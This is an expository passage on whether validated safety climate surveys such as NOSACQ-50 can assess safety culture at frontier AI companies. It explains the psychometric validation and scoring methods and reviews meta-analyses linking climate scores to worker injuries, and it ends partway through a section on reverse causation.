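# Can Validated Safety Climate Surveys Measure Safety Culture Inside AI Developers?

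## Safety culture, safety climate and the questionnaires that measure climate

A safety climate questionnaire is a staff survey about how an organisation treats safety in practice. Employees mark how far they agree with a series of statements, for example that management puts safety before production. Researchers have used these surveys since 1980 in factories, on building sites, in hospitals and on railways. They turn the answers into scores, which let them compare workplaces.

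Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety policies. An outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, wants to know whether managers follow those policies when another round of testing would delay a launch or a restriction would annoy a paying customer. The policy documents cannot answer this question, but a safety climate survey might help because employees often see managers make these decisions.

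A survey may measure safety climate well and still reveal little about safety culture, so inferring a good culture from a good score requires further evidence. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether climate or culture predicts severe accidents.

### Two terms and their origins

The phrase "safety culture" came out of the Chernobyl disaster. Experts who reviewed the accident in 1986 wrote that every operating nuclear power plant needed a "nuclear safety culture" (van Nunen, Reniers and Ponnet, 2022, *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach*). The term broadly means the shared assumptions, values and habits that govern how an organisation treats danger, but researchers have not agreed on a definition or on whether safety culture can be measured.

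The standard account of what makes up a culture comes from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) describes Schein's model as a hidden core with two layers around it. The layers are artefacts, which an observer can see or collect, and espoused values, which members say they care about. The core consists of basic assumptions that members share without stating or even noticing them. At an imaginary refinery, the permit form for welding work is an artefact, and the slogan that anyone may stop an unsafe job is an espoused value. The operators' unspoken certainty that the alarm on tank four is always false would be a basic assumption.

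The term "safety climate" is six years older than "safety culture". In 1980 Dov Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire and tested it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same organisation tended to agree with each other, and organisations with higher average scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Zohar defined climate as workers' "molar and unified set of cognitions" about safety in their organisation, where "molar" means taken as a whole (quoted in Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016, *Safety Climate in Organizations*).

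Later work narrowed the idea to priorities. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that safety competes every day with speed and cost, and that no single procedure can show workers which takes priority. Workers infer this from what happens over time. If a supervisor tells the crew to skip certain safety steps whenever production falls behind, they conclude that speed matters more, whatever the company's official policy. Safety climate therefore means employees' shared perceptions of the priority that safety actually gets in policies, procedures and practices. Zohar and Luria treat management commitment, the part that concerns whether managers put safety first when that means sacrificing something else, as the core of the concept. The outsider also wants to know whether managers at an AI company do this.

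Safety climate refers to shared perceptions. One person's perception, before it is combined with colleagues' answers, is called psychological safety climate. That term is easily confused with psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without penalty.

### Whether a survey can reach culture

Many researchers treat safety climate as the visible part of safety culture. Griffin and Curcuruto describe climate as the surface of the culture as employees perceive it at a given moment, and treat a survey as an indicator of the underlying culture. People can consciously judge how their organisation handles safety, whereas cultural assumptions work more implicitly. Since both concepts concern how an organisation values safety, measuring climate should provide information about culture. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006) take a more modest position in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*.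 They point out that perceptions are part of both definitions, so a survey captures at least that part of the culture, but that surveys generally cannot measure the rest, such as behaviour, values and competencies.

Guldenmund doubts that anyone can infer the core of a culture directly from its surface. On Schein's account, the core is hidden even from the people who hold it, so asking them about it is no use. Everyone around them shares the same assumptions, so they have nothing to compare these with until they meet a different culture or somebody tries to change their own. Guldenmund therefore classes questionnaire answers, which he regards as attitudes, as espoused values whose accuracy is in doubt, along with policy documents and spoken claims that begin "we always". To find the core, a researcher has to collect artefacts and statements, infer the assumptions behind them, predict where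 those assumptions should show up, and check. The researcher repeats these steps until more data add nothing new.

Climate questionnaires can miss assumptions that respondents take for granted. The widely used *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire* (2019), from Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment (NFA), includes the statement that "we who work here" consider minor accidents a normal part of daily work. A crew so used to minor accidents that they no longer count a small burn as one will disagree with the statement and score well. Staff at an AI company who all assumed that a rival would release a dangerous capability anyway could likewise sincerely report that their managers never trade safety for speed.

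The objection has less force against questions about what managers do. A worker can report that a supervisor disregarded a rule without knowing anyone's underlying assumptions. Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011) built the *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* on this principle. They set out to exclude attitudes and treated each respondent as an observer of the group, partly because Clarke's earlier analysis of 19 studies had found that perceptions predicted accidents better than attitudes did. Guldenmund acknowledges that another researcher using his own method might arrive at a different theory of the same company. A regulator could hardly use such a method to compare several companies.

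Climate is therefore only partial evidence about culture, and bad survey results are stronger evidence than good ones. Bad answers from most of the staff are hard to reconcile with a healthy culture, unless people are venting about something else. But staff may also give good answers because they all share a blind spot. Some evaluators combine sources for this reason. A guide to evaluating safety culture from EFCOG (2015), an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, starts from Schein's three levels and uses questionnaires alongside other kinds of data.

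### Three questionnaires

The Nordic form, NOSACQ-50, has 50 statements in seven groups, or dimensions. Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A team from all five Nordic countries began work on it in 2003 and first tested it on construction workers. More than 140,000 people had answered it in over 950 studies by August 2026, according to NFA's *The Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire* (2026). The averages in the table, on a scale from 1 to 4, come from NFA's *Interpreting the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire NOSACQ-50 results*.

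| Dimension | Items | Sample statement | Workers' average | Leaders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management safety priority, commitment and competence | 9 | "Management places safety before production" | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Management safety empowerment | 7 | "Management involves employees in decisions regarding safety" | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Management safety justice | 6 | "Management looks for causes, not guilty persons, when an accident occurs" | 3.03 | 3.23 |
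| Workers' safety commitment | 6 | "We who work here help each other to work safely" | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| Workers' safety priority and refusal of risk | 7 | "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time" | 3.01 | 3.17 |
| Communication, learning and trust in co-workers' competence | 8 | "We who work here can talk freely and openly about safety" | 3.19 | 3.30 |
| Trust in the efficacy of safety systems | 7 | "We who work here consider safety training to be meaningless" | 3.25 | 3.37 |

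Managers and supervisors give higher scores than workers on every dimension, so a company could improve its result by surveying more of its managers. The wording "we who work here" was chosen to steer respondents away from their own habits and towards what the group does. Twenty-one of the 50 statements are reversed, so that agreement indicates a worse safety climate, which helps to identify people who tick the same column throughout. In the first trial, Kines and colleagues dropped 93 of the 753 construction workers because they seemed not to have noticed the reversed statements.

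The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is a hospital survey adapted from one for airline flight crews. Researchers wrote the airline survey after finding that most airline accidents involved breakdowns in teamwork, speaking up and joint decisions among crew members. Sexton and colleagues kept about a quarter of its items and added new ones for medicine. The full Safety Attitudes Questionnaire has 60 statements and takes 10 to 15 minutes. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", with "neutral" in the middle. One statement is "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes."

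The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire has six scales, which cover teamwork climate, safety climate, perceptions of management, job satisfaction, working conditions and stress recognition. Only one of them is safety climate by name. That scale has seven items in the short form that the questionnaire's developers now recommend, according to UTHealth Houston's *Safety Attitudes Questionnaire Short Form Scale Items*. Adding up all six scales and calling the total "safety climate" would count job satisfaction as safety. This problem is called contamination, which means that a questionnaire includes content that doesn't belong to what it is supposed to measure.

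The hospital data also show that a company-wide average can hide large differences between work areas. Sexton and colleagues surveyed 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Overall, one in five respondents reported difficulty speaking up about a problem with patient care, but the share was zero in some clinical areas and half in others.

Zohar and Luria's instrument deals with this unevenness by asking about two levels of management separately. Sixteen statements begin "Top management in this company" and sixteen begin "My direct supervisor", and workers rate each from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree"). One statement about top management is that it quickly corrects any safety hazard, "even if it's costly". One about the supervisor is that he or she "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". The scale has no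 reversed statements, because workers had been reluctant to answer them.

Kines and colleagues, the Nordic team, considered asking separate questions about each level of management but decided against it because workers might struggle to tell the levels apart and the form would have become two or three times as long. Zohar and Luria's results suggest that workers can tell the difference. Among 3,952 production workers in 36 manufacturing plants, company and work-group scores correlated only moderately, at 0.41 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Where a work group's score differed markedly from its company's, the group's score was higher in 84 per cent of cases, which Zohar and Luria read as a sign that those supervisors were more committed to safety than top management was. An AI developer could likewise have a careful team lead and a hurried executive. If the executive decides when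 a model ships, a question about "management" in general would mix employees' views of the executive, which matter most, with their views of the team lead.

### From one person's answers to a score

In NOSACQ-50 the four answers count from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". For a reversed statement, the rule in NFA's *Analysing NOSACQ-50 data* is to subtract the answer from five, so that a high number always means a better climate. An invented worker might fill in the first dimension like this:

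| Statement about management (shortened) | Answer | Raw number | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages work by the rules on a tight schedule | Agree | 3 | 3 |
| Gives everyone the necessary safety information | Agree | 3 | 3 |
| Looks the other way at carelessness (reversed) | Disagree | 2 | 3 |
| Places safety before production | Disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Accepts risk-taking on a tight schedule (reversed) | Agree | 3 | 2 |
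| Has our confidence in its handling of safety | Agree | 3 | 3 |
| Has problems from safety rounds corrected at once | Disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores risks that come to light (reversed) | Disagree | 2 | 3 |
| Lacks the ability to deal with safety (reversed) | Strongly disagree | 1 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 25, and dividing by the nine answers gives 2.78, which is this worker's psychological safety climate for the dimension. The group's score is the average of its members' scores. Workers may skip questions, and their total is then divided by the number they answered. If someone answers fewer than half the items in a dimension, the analyst discards that person's answers for it.

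Three of the nine statements set safety against schedule or production. The worker's average is 2.33 on those three and 3.00 on the other six, so the overall score of 2.78 makes management look better at handling these conflicts than this worker thinks it is. If the worker had left the statement about production blank, perhaps out of caution, the overall score would have risen to 2.88.

By NFA's rule of thumb, a score below 2.70 is low, 2.70 to 2.99 fairly low, 3.00 to 3.30 fairly good, and anything higher good. These bands are based on a database that over-represents companies interested in being measured, many of which already manage safety actively, and NFA recommends comparisons with it only "for the sake of curiosity". NFA also warns that the results reflect perceptions and not necessarily actual conditions, and that companies should not treat them as a "grade book". The same page mentions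 a master's student's proposal to match the bands to five levels of safety culture, from "pathological" to "generative". That would mean inferring a company's safety culture directly from its climate score, an inference that Guldenmund disputes.

The other two instruments are scored similarly. Zohar and Luria average the 16 ratings at each level and use the spread of answers to gauge how much employees agree with one another. Sexton and colleagues also calculate averages, but for hospital staff they add the percentage in each clinical area who agree slightly or strongly. This percentage is easier to understand, but it doesn't distinguish a nurse who is neutral from one who strongly disagrees.

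### What "validated" means

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by several kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores predict later outcomes. Discriminant validity is how much its scores differ from measures of other things, such as staffing or job satisfaction.

A questionnaire can do well on one of these while the others remain unresolved. Zohar and Luria have better evidence on prediction than Kines and colleagues. During the three months after Zohar and Luria's survey, observers checked each work group seven times and a safety inspector audited each plant. Higher scores for top management went with better audits (a correlation of 0.46), and higher scores for supervisors went with more safe behaviour on the shop floor (0.38). These results are more convincing because the workers did not supply the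 outcomes themselves, although audits do not measure accidents. Kines and colleagues tested NOSACQ-50 against workers' own ratings of their motivation, their behaviour and the level of safety, so a worker's good mood could raise both the questionnaire scores and the ratings.

Zohar and Luria argue for the discriminant validity of safety climate by distinguishing it from leadership. Leadership questionnaires measure how well supervisors and their staff get on, whereas climate questions concern the supervisor's commitment to safety. A well-liked supervisor can still fail to enforce safety rules. This argument does not show whether climate scores differ from measures of budget or staffing.

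"Validated" means "validated for some purpose, among some group of people". Sexton and colleagues did not analyse the construct validity of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire in their 2006 study, and they could not check whether its six scales held together in the same way across countries and professions. Deilkås and Hofoss (2008), in *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, translated the form and tested it again in 47 units of a Norwegian university hospital. Curcuruto (2018), in *Multilevel Safety Climate in the UK Rail Industry*, retested Zohar and Luria's scale when it moved from factories to railway maintenance. Software development differs from factory work more than railway maintenance does. For example, one of the scale's statements about supervisors concerns wearing protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable, and a machine-learning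 engineer would not know how to answer it.

Beus (2019) points out that earlier validation studies mostly examined individual answers and did not check whether the combined answers of a group keep the same properties. A regulator would want to use a scale to rank companies, but a scale that distinguishes well between individual perceptions might still rank companies poorly.

A validation study in which nobody had anything to lose cannot show how a questionnaire would perform if a licence or a share price depended on the result. In Zohar and Luria's study, workers answered anonymously, the researchers collected the forms on the spot, and management could not tell who had taken part. The plants received a workshop in return. With more at stake, managers would have a reason to influence the answers, and staff would have a reason to slant them.

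## How a safety climate questionnaire is validated

To validate a questionnaire, researchers write statements from a definition, find out which statements have correlated answers, check that each set gives a consistent score, and check that different kinds of respondents read the statements the same way. Safety climate requires another step because it is a property of a group. Members of a team must agree with each other, and differ from other teams, before their average answer can describe a team climate.

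The Nordic questionnaire, NOSACQ-50, is a useful example because Kines and colleagues published each stage of its validation, including the awkward results. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) did similar work in *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, but they used a stricter definition of safety climate and tested their 30 items on workgroups as well as individuals.

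### Writing the items

Kines and colleagues started with 26 statements about management and 41 about the workgroup, some from the literature and some new. They left out perceived risk because personality and personal habits influence it strongly. They then asked six people who knew nothing about safety research to sort the 41 workgroup statements, printed on cards, by placing each card on the sheet describing the dimension it seemed to fit. On average, only 52 per cent of the placements matched the dimension the researchers intended, and for some statements none did. The team reworded, moved or deleted the 16 statements that fell below 50 per cent.

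Card sorting reveals statements that ordinary readers connect with the wrong topic, but not topics missing from the questionnaire, because the sorters see only the cards they are given.

Beus and colleagues tried to avoid gaps by collecting the questions other researchers had asked. They obtained 62 of the 67 distinct questionnaires they had found, with 1,504 items in total, and checked each item against the definition of safety climate. They threw out 570 items, more than a third, because they measured something else. For example, "My job is hazardous" describes the work, not the priority of safety. After removing duplicates, badly written items and items that suited only one industry, they had 133 left.

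Items that don't measure safety climate can make a questionnaire look more valid than it is. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies and found that questionnaires contaminated with such items had stronger correlations with injuries. For example, questions about hazards lower the scores of dangerous workplaces, which have more injuries even when their managers are careful. A strong correlation with injuries therefore doesn't show that a questionnaire's items were well chosen.

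### Finding the dimensions

Workers who think management puts safety before production may also tend to think it corrects hazards quickly, while their opinions of co-workers may be unrelated to either view. Factor analysis explains such patterns by assuming a few unobserved variables, called factors, that each influence several answers. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor.

Exploratory factor analysis identifies which items group together based on the survey answers. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the groups beforehand and calculates how well this model reproduces the observed pattern of answers. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.90.

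Kines and colleagues expected the management items to form a single dimension. Among 660 construction workers, a one-factor model came close to an acceptable fit, with a CFI of 0.88. In the exploratory analysis, one rule of thumb supported one factor and another supported four. Two of the four were empowerment and justice. The other two both covered management's priority and competence, one with the positively worded statements and the other with the reversed ones. The researchers recognised that the wording had caused this split and merged the two factors. The resulting three-factor model fitted slightly better, with a CFI of 0.90, but its factors correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.86.

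The workgroup items went through a similar process. The team planned six dimensions but ended with four, after merging two pairs that correlated at about 0.9 and dropping 11 items. The seven dimensions of NOSACQ-50 therefore come partly from the data and partly from the team's reasonable decisions.

A model chosen and tested on the same answers may fit the quirks of that sample, so it should be tested again on other samples. Kines and colleagues retested their structure on 288 Swedish food workers (CFI 0.88) and on a mixed group of 160 people (CFI 0.86). They describe the fit as borderline in several instances and attribute this mainly to the reversed statements.

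Beus and colleagues built replication into the design. They paid 1,505 people to answer all 133 items online, but discarded 63 per cent of the respondents for careless answers. (One statement included to catch careless respondents was "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property.") They used the answers of 333 of the remaining 562 people to choose a structure for the questionnaire and those of the other 229 to check it, then repeated the check on 595 employees of a defence company.

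The researchers' final model has seven factors, such as leader commitment and safety training, which all reflect one overarching factor. A model without the overarching factor fitted equally well, so they chose between the two on theoretical grounds. The comparative fit index (CFI) rose from 0.76 to 0.95 when they cut the questionnaire to 30 items. They attribute the low initial figure to the large number of items. But they also kept the items with the highest loadings, meaning those most strongly related to their factors, and selecting items this way tends to improve the fit.

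Factor analysis can reveal items that do not fit, dimensions that overlap and effects of wording. Researchers name the factors themselves, and the analysis cannot show whether a name is right. For example, if employees who like their boss answered every statement favourably, the analysis would produce a strong general factor that looked just like safety climate.

### Internal consistency

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of items ranks respondents. For J items with similar spread and an average correlation of r̄ between them, it is approximately

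α = J·r̄ / (1 + (J − 1)·r̄)

Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least 0.70. A low alpha can mean that the items have little in common or that there are too few of them. In the first Nordic trial, the four-item scales for empowerment and justice had alphas of 0.73 and 0.71, the lowest of the seven scales. Kines and colleagues added three items to the empowerment scale and two to the justice scale, and among the food workers the alphas were 0.88 and 0.81. The extra items alone would raise the original alphas to about 0.83 and 0.79, which accounts for most of the increase.

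Because adding items raises alpha, a high alpha is weak evidence that the items in a long questionnaire are closely related. Thirty items with an average correlation of only 0.20 would reach 0.88. Alpha also rises when items nearly repeat each other. The six leader-commitment items of Beus and colleagues include "My supervisor takes the lead on safety issues" and "My supervisor places a strong emphasis on workplace safety". In one company's workgroups, the alpha for these six items was 0.99, which implies an average correlation of about 0.94, so most of the items add almost no information.

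Alpha doesn't detect contamination either. Ten good questions about job satisfaction would have a high alpha under the heading "safety climate".

### Whether items mean the same to different groups

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same perception give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Suppose a Danish crew and a Finnish crew have equally good managers, but one statement sounds stronger in the Finnish translation, so fewer people agree with it. The Finnish crew will then score lower only because of the translation.

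Kines and colleagues looked for such differences between the five Nordic countries using confirmatory factor analysis on all five at once and Rasch analysis, which estimates how difficult each statement is to agree with. Both methods showed that some items worked differently across countries, though mostly only slightly. The team discarded nine affected items about management because enough others remained. It kept the affected workgroup items to avoid making those scales too short, and asked users to keep this in mind when comparing countries. The sample was also smaller than guidelines recommend for a model this complex.

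The same paper recommends testing the questionnaire again for every new translation. That is a lot of work for a questionnaire that had 55 language versions in November 2026, according to NFA's *Safety Climate Questionnaire* page.

Rasch analysis is also the reason NOSACQ-50 has no neutral option. The prototype offered "neither agree nor disagree", which some workers seemed to use for "I don't know", so the answers did not form an orderly scale from bad to good. Kines and colleagues gave five options to half of a group of 139 construction workers and four to the other half. Answers were disordered on 22 items in the five-option version and on three in the four-option version.

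The questionnaire by Beus and colleagues had the same factor structure among Chilean miners, who answered in Spanish, and at two American petrochemical sites. The structure was also the same in hazardous occupations as in accounting and finance, which is mildly encouraging for surveying office workers at an AI company. However, a common structure is the weakest form of invariance. To compare averages, researchers also need evidence that people in different groups who have the same perceptions give the same answers.

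An invariance test compares groups, so it cannot detect a misunderstanding that all of them share. If engineers at an AI developer took "safety" to mean preventing help with weapons and customer support staff took it to mean avoiding rude replies, the test might detect the difference. If everyone at the company took it to mean avoiding rude replies, the items could pass, but a good score would not show whether the company made preventing help with weapons a priority.

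### Agreement within a group

An average can hide a disagreement. The usual index of agreement on a single item is

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²_E

where s² is the variance of the group's answers and σ²_E is the variance that random answers would have. If all A answer options are equally likely, σ²_E = (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale and 1.25 on the four-point scale of NOSACQ-50. An r_wg of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the answers are as spread out as random ones.

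Two invented teams of five people answer one item on a five-point scale:

| Team | Answers | Average | s² | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| B | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | −1.40 |

The teams have the same climate level but differ in climate strength, the degree to which a group agrees. Team A's climate is strong because its members give similar ratings, even though those ratings are mediocre. Members of team B disagree so much that the team's average doesn't match any member's rating.

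Researchers often reset negative values to zero. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, points out that this discards information, since a negative value suggests that a group has split into camps. If team B were a department in which two safety researchers disagreed with three product engineers, the split would matter more to an outsider than the average of 3.4. Researchers also study whether strength changes the predictive value of the average, since they expect a shared perception to guide behaviour more consistently than a disputed one.

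For a questionnaire with J items, researchers commonly use a version that combines them:

r_wg(J) = J·r / (J·r + 1 − r)

Here r is the single-item index calculated from the average variance of the items. For a given r, the combined index rises steeply as items are added. If r is 0.25, the combined index is 0.40 for two items, 0.77 for ten and 0.91 for thirty. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for averaging a group's answers. O'Neill traces this cutoff largely to a phone call. A 30-item questionnaire can reach 0.70 even when the variance of its answers is about 93 per cent of the variance expected from random answers.

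The cutoff can also be too strict for a short questionnaire in a large group. In a simulation from the software manual *Multilevel Models in R*, groups of 42 people answered three items at random, and only one in twenty of these groups scored above 0.35. The real groups in the manual's example averaged 0.58, which is below the usual cutoff but shows much more agreement than chance would produce.

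Beus and colleagues report a median of 0.99 for their workgroups. Working backwards through the formula gives about 0.77 for a single item, which is good but less impressive. They also tried a stricter comparison, in which random answers lean towards the favourable end because people may not want to criticise their bosses, and the median was still 0.97. In one company, their questionnaire had a median of 0.99 and an older ten-item scale by Zohar had 0.94, which they count in their questionnaire's favour. The single-item equivalents are roughly 0.77 and 0.61, so some advantage remains after allowing for the questionnaires' different lengths.

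### Differences between groups

Agreement within teams isn't enough. If every employee in every team politely ticked "agree", r_wg would be 1 everywhere and the survey could not distinguish one team from another. Researchers therefore also compare the variation between groups with the variation inside them, using two intraclass correlations:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)·MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

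In these formulas, k is the number of people per group. MSW, the within-group mean square, is the average variance among members of the same group. MSB, the between-group mean square, is k times the variance of the group averages. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that group membership explains. ICC(2) is the reliability of the group averages, meaning how closely a second survey of similar people in the same groups would reproduce the differences between them.

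Take an invented AI company with teams of 10, an MSB of 1.8 and an MSW of 0.9:

ICC(1) = (1.8 − 0.9) / (1.8 + 9 × 0.9) = 0.9 / 9.9 = 0.09

ICC(2) = (1.8 − 0.9) / 1.8 = 0.50

The variance of the team averages is 1.8/10, or 0.18. If all teams had the same climate, averages of 10 people would still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.9/10, or 0.09. Half of the variance between team averages is therefore noise. The margin of error for one team's average is about 0.6 points either way, so the company could not safely conclude that a team averaging 3.8 has a better climate than a team averaging 3.4.

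More respondents per team would help. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability for any group size:

ICC(2) = k·ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC(1))

With these figures, a team would need about 24 people to reach 0.70. Few engineering teams are that large. The company could combine teams into departments, but then it would mix people who answer to different supervisors.

NOSACQ-50 has the same problem. Kines and colleagues calculated both figures for 34 construction sites with about 16 respondents each. The last column of the table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to their rounded results.

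| Dimension | ICC(1) | ICC(2) | People per site needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management priority, commitment and competence | 0.19 | 0.79 | 10 |
| Management empowerment | 0.11 | 0.67 | 19 |
| Management justice | 0.10 | 0.63 | 21 |
| Workers' commitment | 0.09 | 0.60 | 24 |
| Workers' priority and refusal of risk | 0.08 | 0.58 | 27 |
| Communication, learning and trust | 0.08 | 0.57 | 27 |
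| Trust in safety systems | 0.10 | 0.65 | 21 |

Scores on all seven dimensions differed significantly between sites, and site explained more of the variation in each of them than in workers' own motivation, where ICC(1) was 0.04. This supports the claim that the questionnaire measures something that workers at a site share. But only the dimension about management's priorities, which an outsider would care about most, reached an ICC(2) of 0.70. The workgroups that Beus and colleagues studied had a higher ICC(1), 0.22, but averaged only about seven people, which kept ICC(2) at 0.65.

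How much an unreliable average matters depends on how it is used. *Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models* (Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks, 2017) illustrates this with people who estimate the temperature of a room. Only about 15 per cent of the variation in their estimates comes from differences between rooms. In a simulation with 100 rooms, different people estimated the temperatures on each of two consecutive days. The true temperatures did not change, so perfect measurement would give a correlation of 1 between the two days' averages. The correlation was 0.94 with 100 people per room, 0.61 with ten, and 0.24 with two.

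Bliese and colleagues could detect the relationship even with two people per room, because there were many rooms. A researcher with a hundred teams can likewise find a link between climate and accidents from fairly unreliable team averages, although the link will look weaker than it is. A regulator who wants to judge one team can't make up for an unreliable average by including more teams.

When whole companies are compared, however, a survey with 500 respondents per company would have an ICC(2) of 0.91 even if employer explained only 2 per cent of the variation in answers. The ranking of companies would be reproducible, even though colleagues differed almost as much as people from different companies. Since there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, any estimate of how much they differ would also be rough.

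### How many dimensions there are

Beus and colleagues reported in their review of injury studies that questionnaires published by 2010 had between one and twelve factors. NOSACQ-50 added a seven-factor structure. *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that one factor for top management and one for direct supervisors were enough among 1,570 employees of Shanghai Disney Resort. Both models fit almost perfectly, with comparative fit indices above 0.99.

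Much of this variety comes from the choice of items, so the number of factors reflects the questionnaire as much as it reflects safety climate. Many researchers based their questions on interviews in a single industry, and factor analysis can only group the questions that were asked. For example, Lyu and colleagues used 19 items derived from Zohar and Luria's scale, all about what managers do, so a separate factor for co-workers could not appear.

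Thirty years of research haven't brought the questionnaires closer together, which suggests that safety climate has no fixed set of dimensions. The overall score seems more consistent across questionnaires than the dimensions do. Across 64 workgroups, the 30-item questionnaire of Beus and colleagues correlated at 0.81 with Zohar's ten-item scale, although the two have different structures. The dimensions of the Nordic questionnaire also correlate strongly with one another. Most of these questionnaires therefore probably measure one broad perception, which each team of researchers divides up differently.

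It is less clear that this broad perception is specific to safety. Beus and colleagues also asked how safely people in the workgroup behaved. The answers correlated with safety climate at 0.80 across groups, and the researchers concede that the two were "empirically indistinguishable". They suspect this was partly because the questions had similar wording and used the same answer scale. People's general opinion of their workplace could also have raised the correlation.

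Scores for individual dimensions are less trustworthy than the total score. Kines and colleagues present them as a way to find specific weaknesses, but among the Swedish food workers, management priority and management empowerment each had an alpha of 0.88 and correlated at 0.80, so the difference between one person's two scores has a reliability of only about 0.40. Averaging over a large group would make the difference more reliable. In a small team at an AI developer, a good score on priority and a poor one on empowerment might reflect only measurement error.

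### What internal tests leave open

In the Nordic trials, the workers who answered the climate questionnaire also reported the outcomes used to validate it. On six of the seven dimensions, construction sites with better scores reported fewer broken safety rules. Kines and colleagues argue that individual moods affect site averages less, but they still call for outcomes from another source. Even without accident records, they could have taken the climate scores from half of the workers at each site and the reports of broken rules from the other half.

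A questionnaire could pass every internal test and still predict nothing about whether a company releases a dangerous model. For example, a questionnaire could ask staff at several AI companies about their canteens. The questions about food, queues and prices would probably form sensible factors with high alphas, and they might work equally well for engineers and lawyers. Colleagues who ate the same food would give similar answers, and average scores would differ between companies with different cooks.

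Safety climate is plausibly connected with accidents, but accident records are needed to measure how strongly. In the company that shared its records with Beus and colleagues, the 30-item questionnaire had an alpha of 0.98 across workgroups. Its scores correlated at −0.18 with safety incidents over the following six months and at −0.25 with injuries.

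## Worker injuries in construction and other industries

A correlation of −0.25 in one company may be due largely to chance or to something peculiar about that company. To get a more reliable estimate, researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their correlations and gives larger studies more weight. They usually also correct the average for measurement error, which weakens correlations. A negative correlation means workplaces with a better safety climate tend to have fewer injuries.

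### Three pooled analyses

According to Beus and colleagues (2010), Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation between safety climate and injuries of −0.22 in retrospective studies, which count injuries from before the survey, and −0.33 in prospective studies, which count injuries after it. These figures suggest that climate predicts injuries fairly well, but Clarke averaged studies of individual workers together with studies of whole groups, and the two kinds give very different results.

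*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) collected 90 published studies of safe behaviour and accidents at work. An individual worker's perception of safety climate had an average correlation of only −0.14 with accidents, while a group's shared climate had a correlation of −0.39 with the group's accidents.

Chance probably explains part of this gap. Most workers go a year without an injury even on a badly run site, and who gets hurt depends a lot on chance. Adding up injuries across a group evens out some of that chance. Christian and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that perceptions shared by coworkers influence their behavior more than the differing views of individuals do.

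They also tested a theory that a good climate teaches workers more about safety and motivates them to apply it, so they behave more safely and have fewer accidents. Among individuals, climate correlated at 0.49 with safe behaviour, and safe behaviour correlated at −0.31 with accidents. If climate affected accidents only through behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be about 0.49 × −0.31, or −0.15, which is close to the −0.14 they found. The match is encouraging, but they classed most of the studies as concurrent, so other causal explanations could also fit these correlations.

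Unlike Christian and colleagues, Beus and colleagues sorted the studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. They also treated individuals and groups separately.

| Meta-analysis | Unit | Timing of injuries | Corrected correlation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Not separated | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Not separated | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |
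| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Before the survey | −0.16 | 32 samples, 16,011 people |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Before the survey | −0.29 | 10 samples, 251 groups |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | After the survey | −0.24 | 11 samples, 448 groups |

Beus and colleagues found only one study that measured individuals' perceptions first and their injuries later (a correlation of −0.28 among 49 workers), so they could not calculate an average for that design. The many retrospective studies of individuals they collected gave weak correlations. If Clarke's collection had a similar mix, those studies would have weakened its average retrospective correlation, which may be why its prospective studies looked stronger.

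The figure of −0.39 is harder to reconcile with the rest. Mixing retrospective and prospective studies cannot explain it, because both group results from Beus and colleagues are weaker. Publication bias might explain it, because journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect. Christian and colleagues used only published articles, whereas Beus and colleagues also looked for unpublished studies. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since none of the three group averages comes from more than 13 samples. The prospective figure of −0.24 is the most relevant of these estimates for forecasting injuries from a survey.

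### Accidents also change climate scores

If a crane drops its load in March and the company surveys the crew in June, the crew will probably think worse of management's commitment to safety than it did in February. An analyst who compares the June scores with the accidents since January will find that a poor climate is associated with more accidents, even if climate had no effect on them.

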